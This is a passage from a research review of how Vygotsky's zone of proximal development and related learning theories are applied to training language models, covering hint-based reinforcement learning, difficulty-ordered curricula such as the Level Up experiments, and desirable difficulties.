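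*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to Vygotsky's definition. Its method gives hints only on problems where every unaided attempt failed, and some of these problems then become solvable. But GRPO learns nothing from a problem if every attempt still fails, so the advantage of solvable problems follows from how the algorithm calculates rewards, whether or not Vygotsky was right about children. *STRETCH the Boundaries* (2026) lists SEELE among applications of the theory. SEELE adjusts hint length to keep success near 50%, but that target comes from reinforcement-learning theory, and Vygotsky's definition does not specify a success rate.

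Other papers use the zone to order training. *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation* (2026) limits how much difficulty can increase between stages. *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025) has a teacher model write at successively higher levels of a standard scale for language learners. A fixed sequence of levels is based on nominal difficulty, so it may not match what a particular model can do.

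Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up*, ran a better test of ordering, although it involved no help. They ranked models from weakest to strongest and looked for problems that every model below a certain level failed and every model at or above it solved. They then trained Qwen models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on these problems in different orders. Going from easier to harder levels gave better results on new school mathematics problems than random order. Starting with the hardest level did worse than random in the two main experiments. The paper also cites several earlier studies in which ordering the data brought no benefit, especially with large, clean datasets.

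A related theory, *desirable difficulties*, holds that people often remember more when practice is harder, for example because it mixes different tasks. In laboratory studies of movement, random practice usually led to better retention than blocked practice, which groups attempts by task. Inamdar and colleagues found that an ordered schedule beat a random one, but they ordered problems by difficulty rather than grouping them by task, so their result does not directly contradict the human findings.
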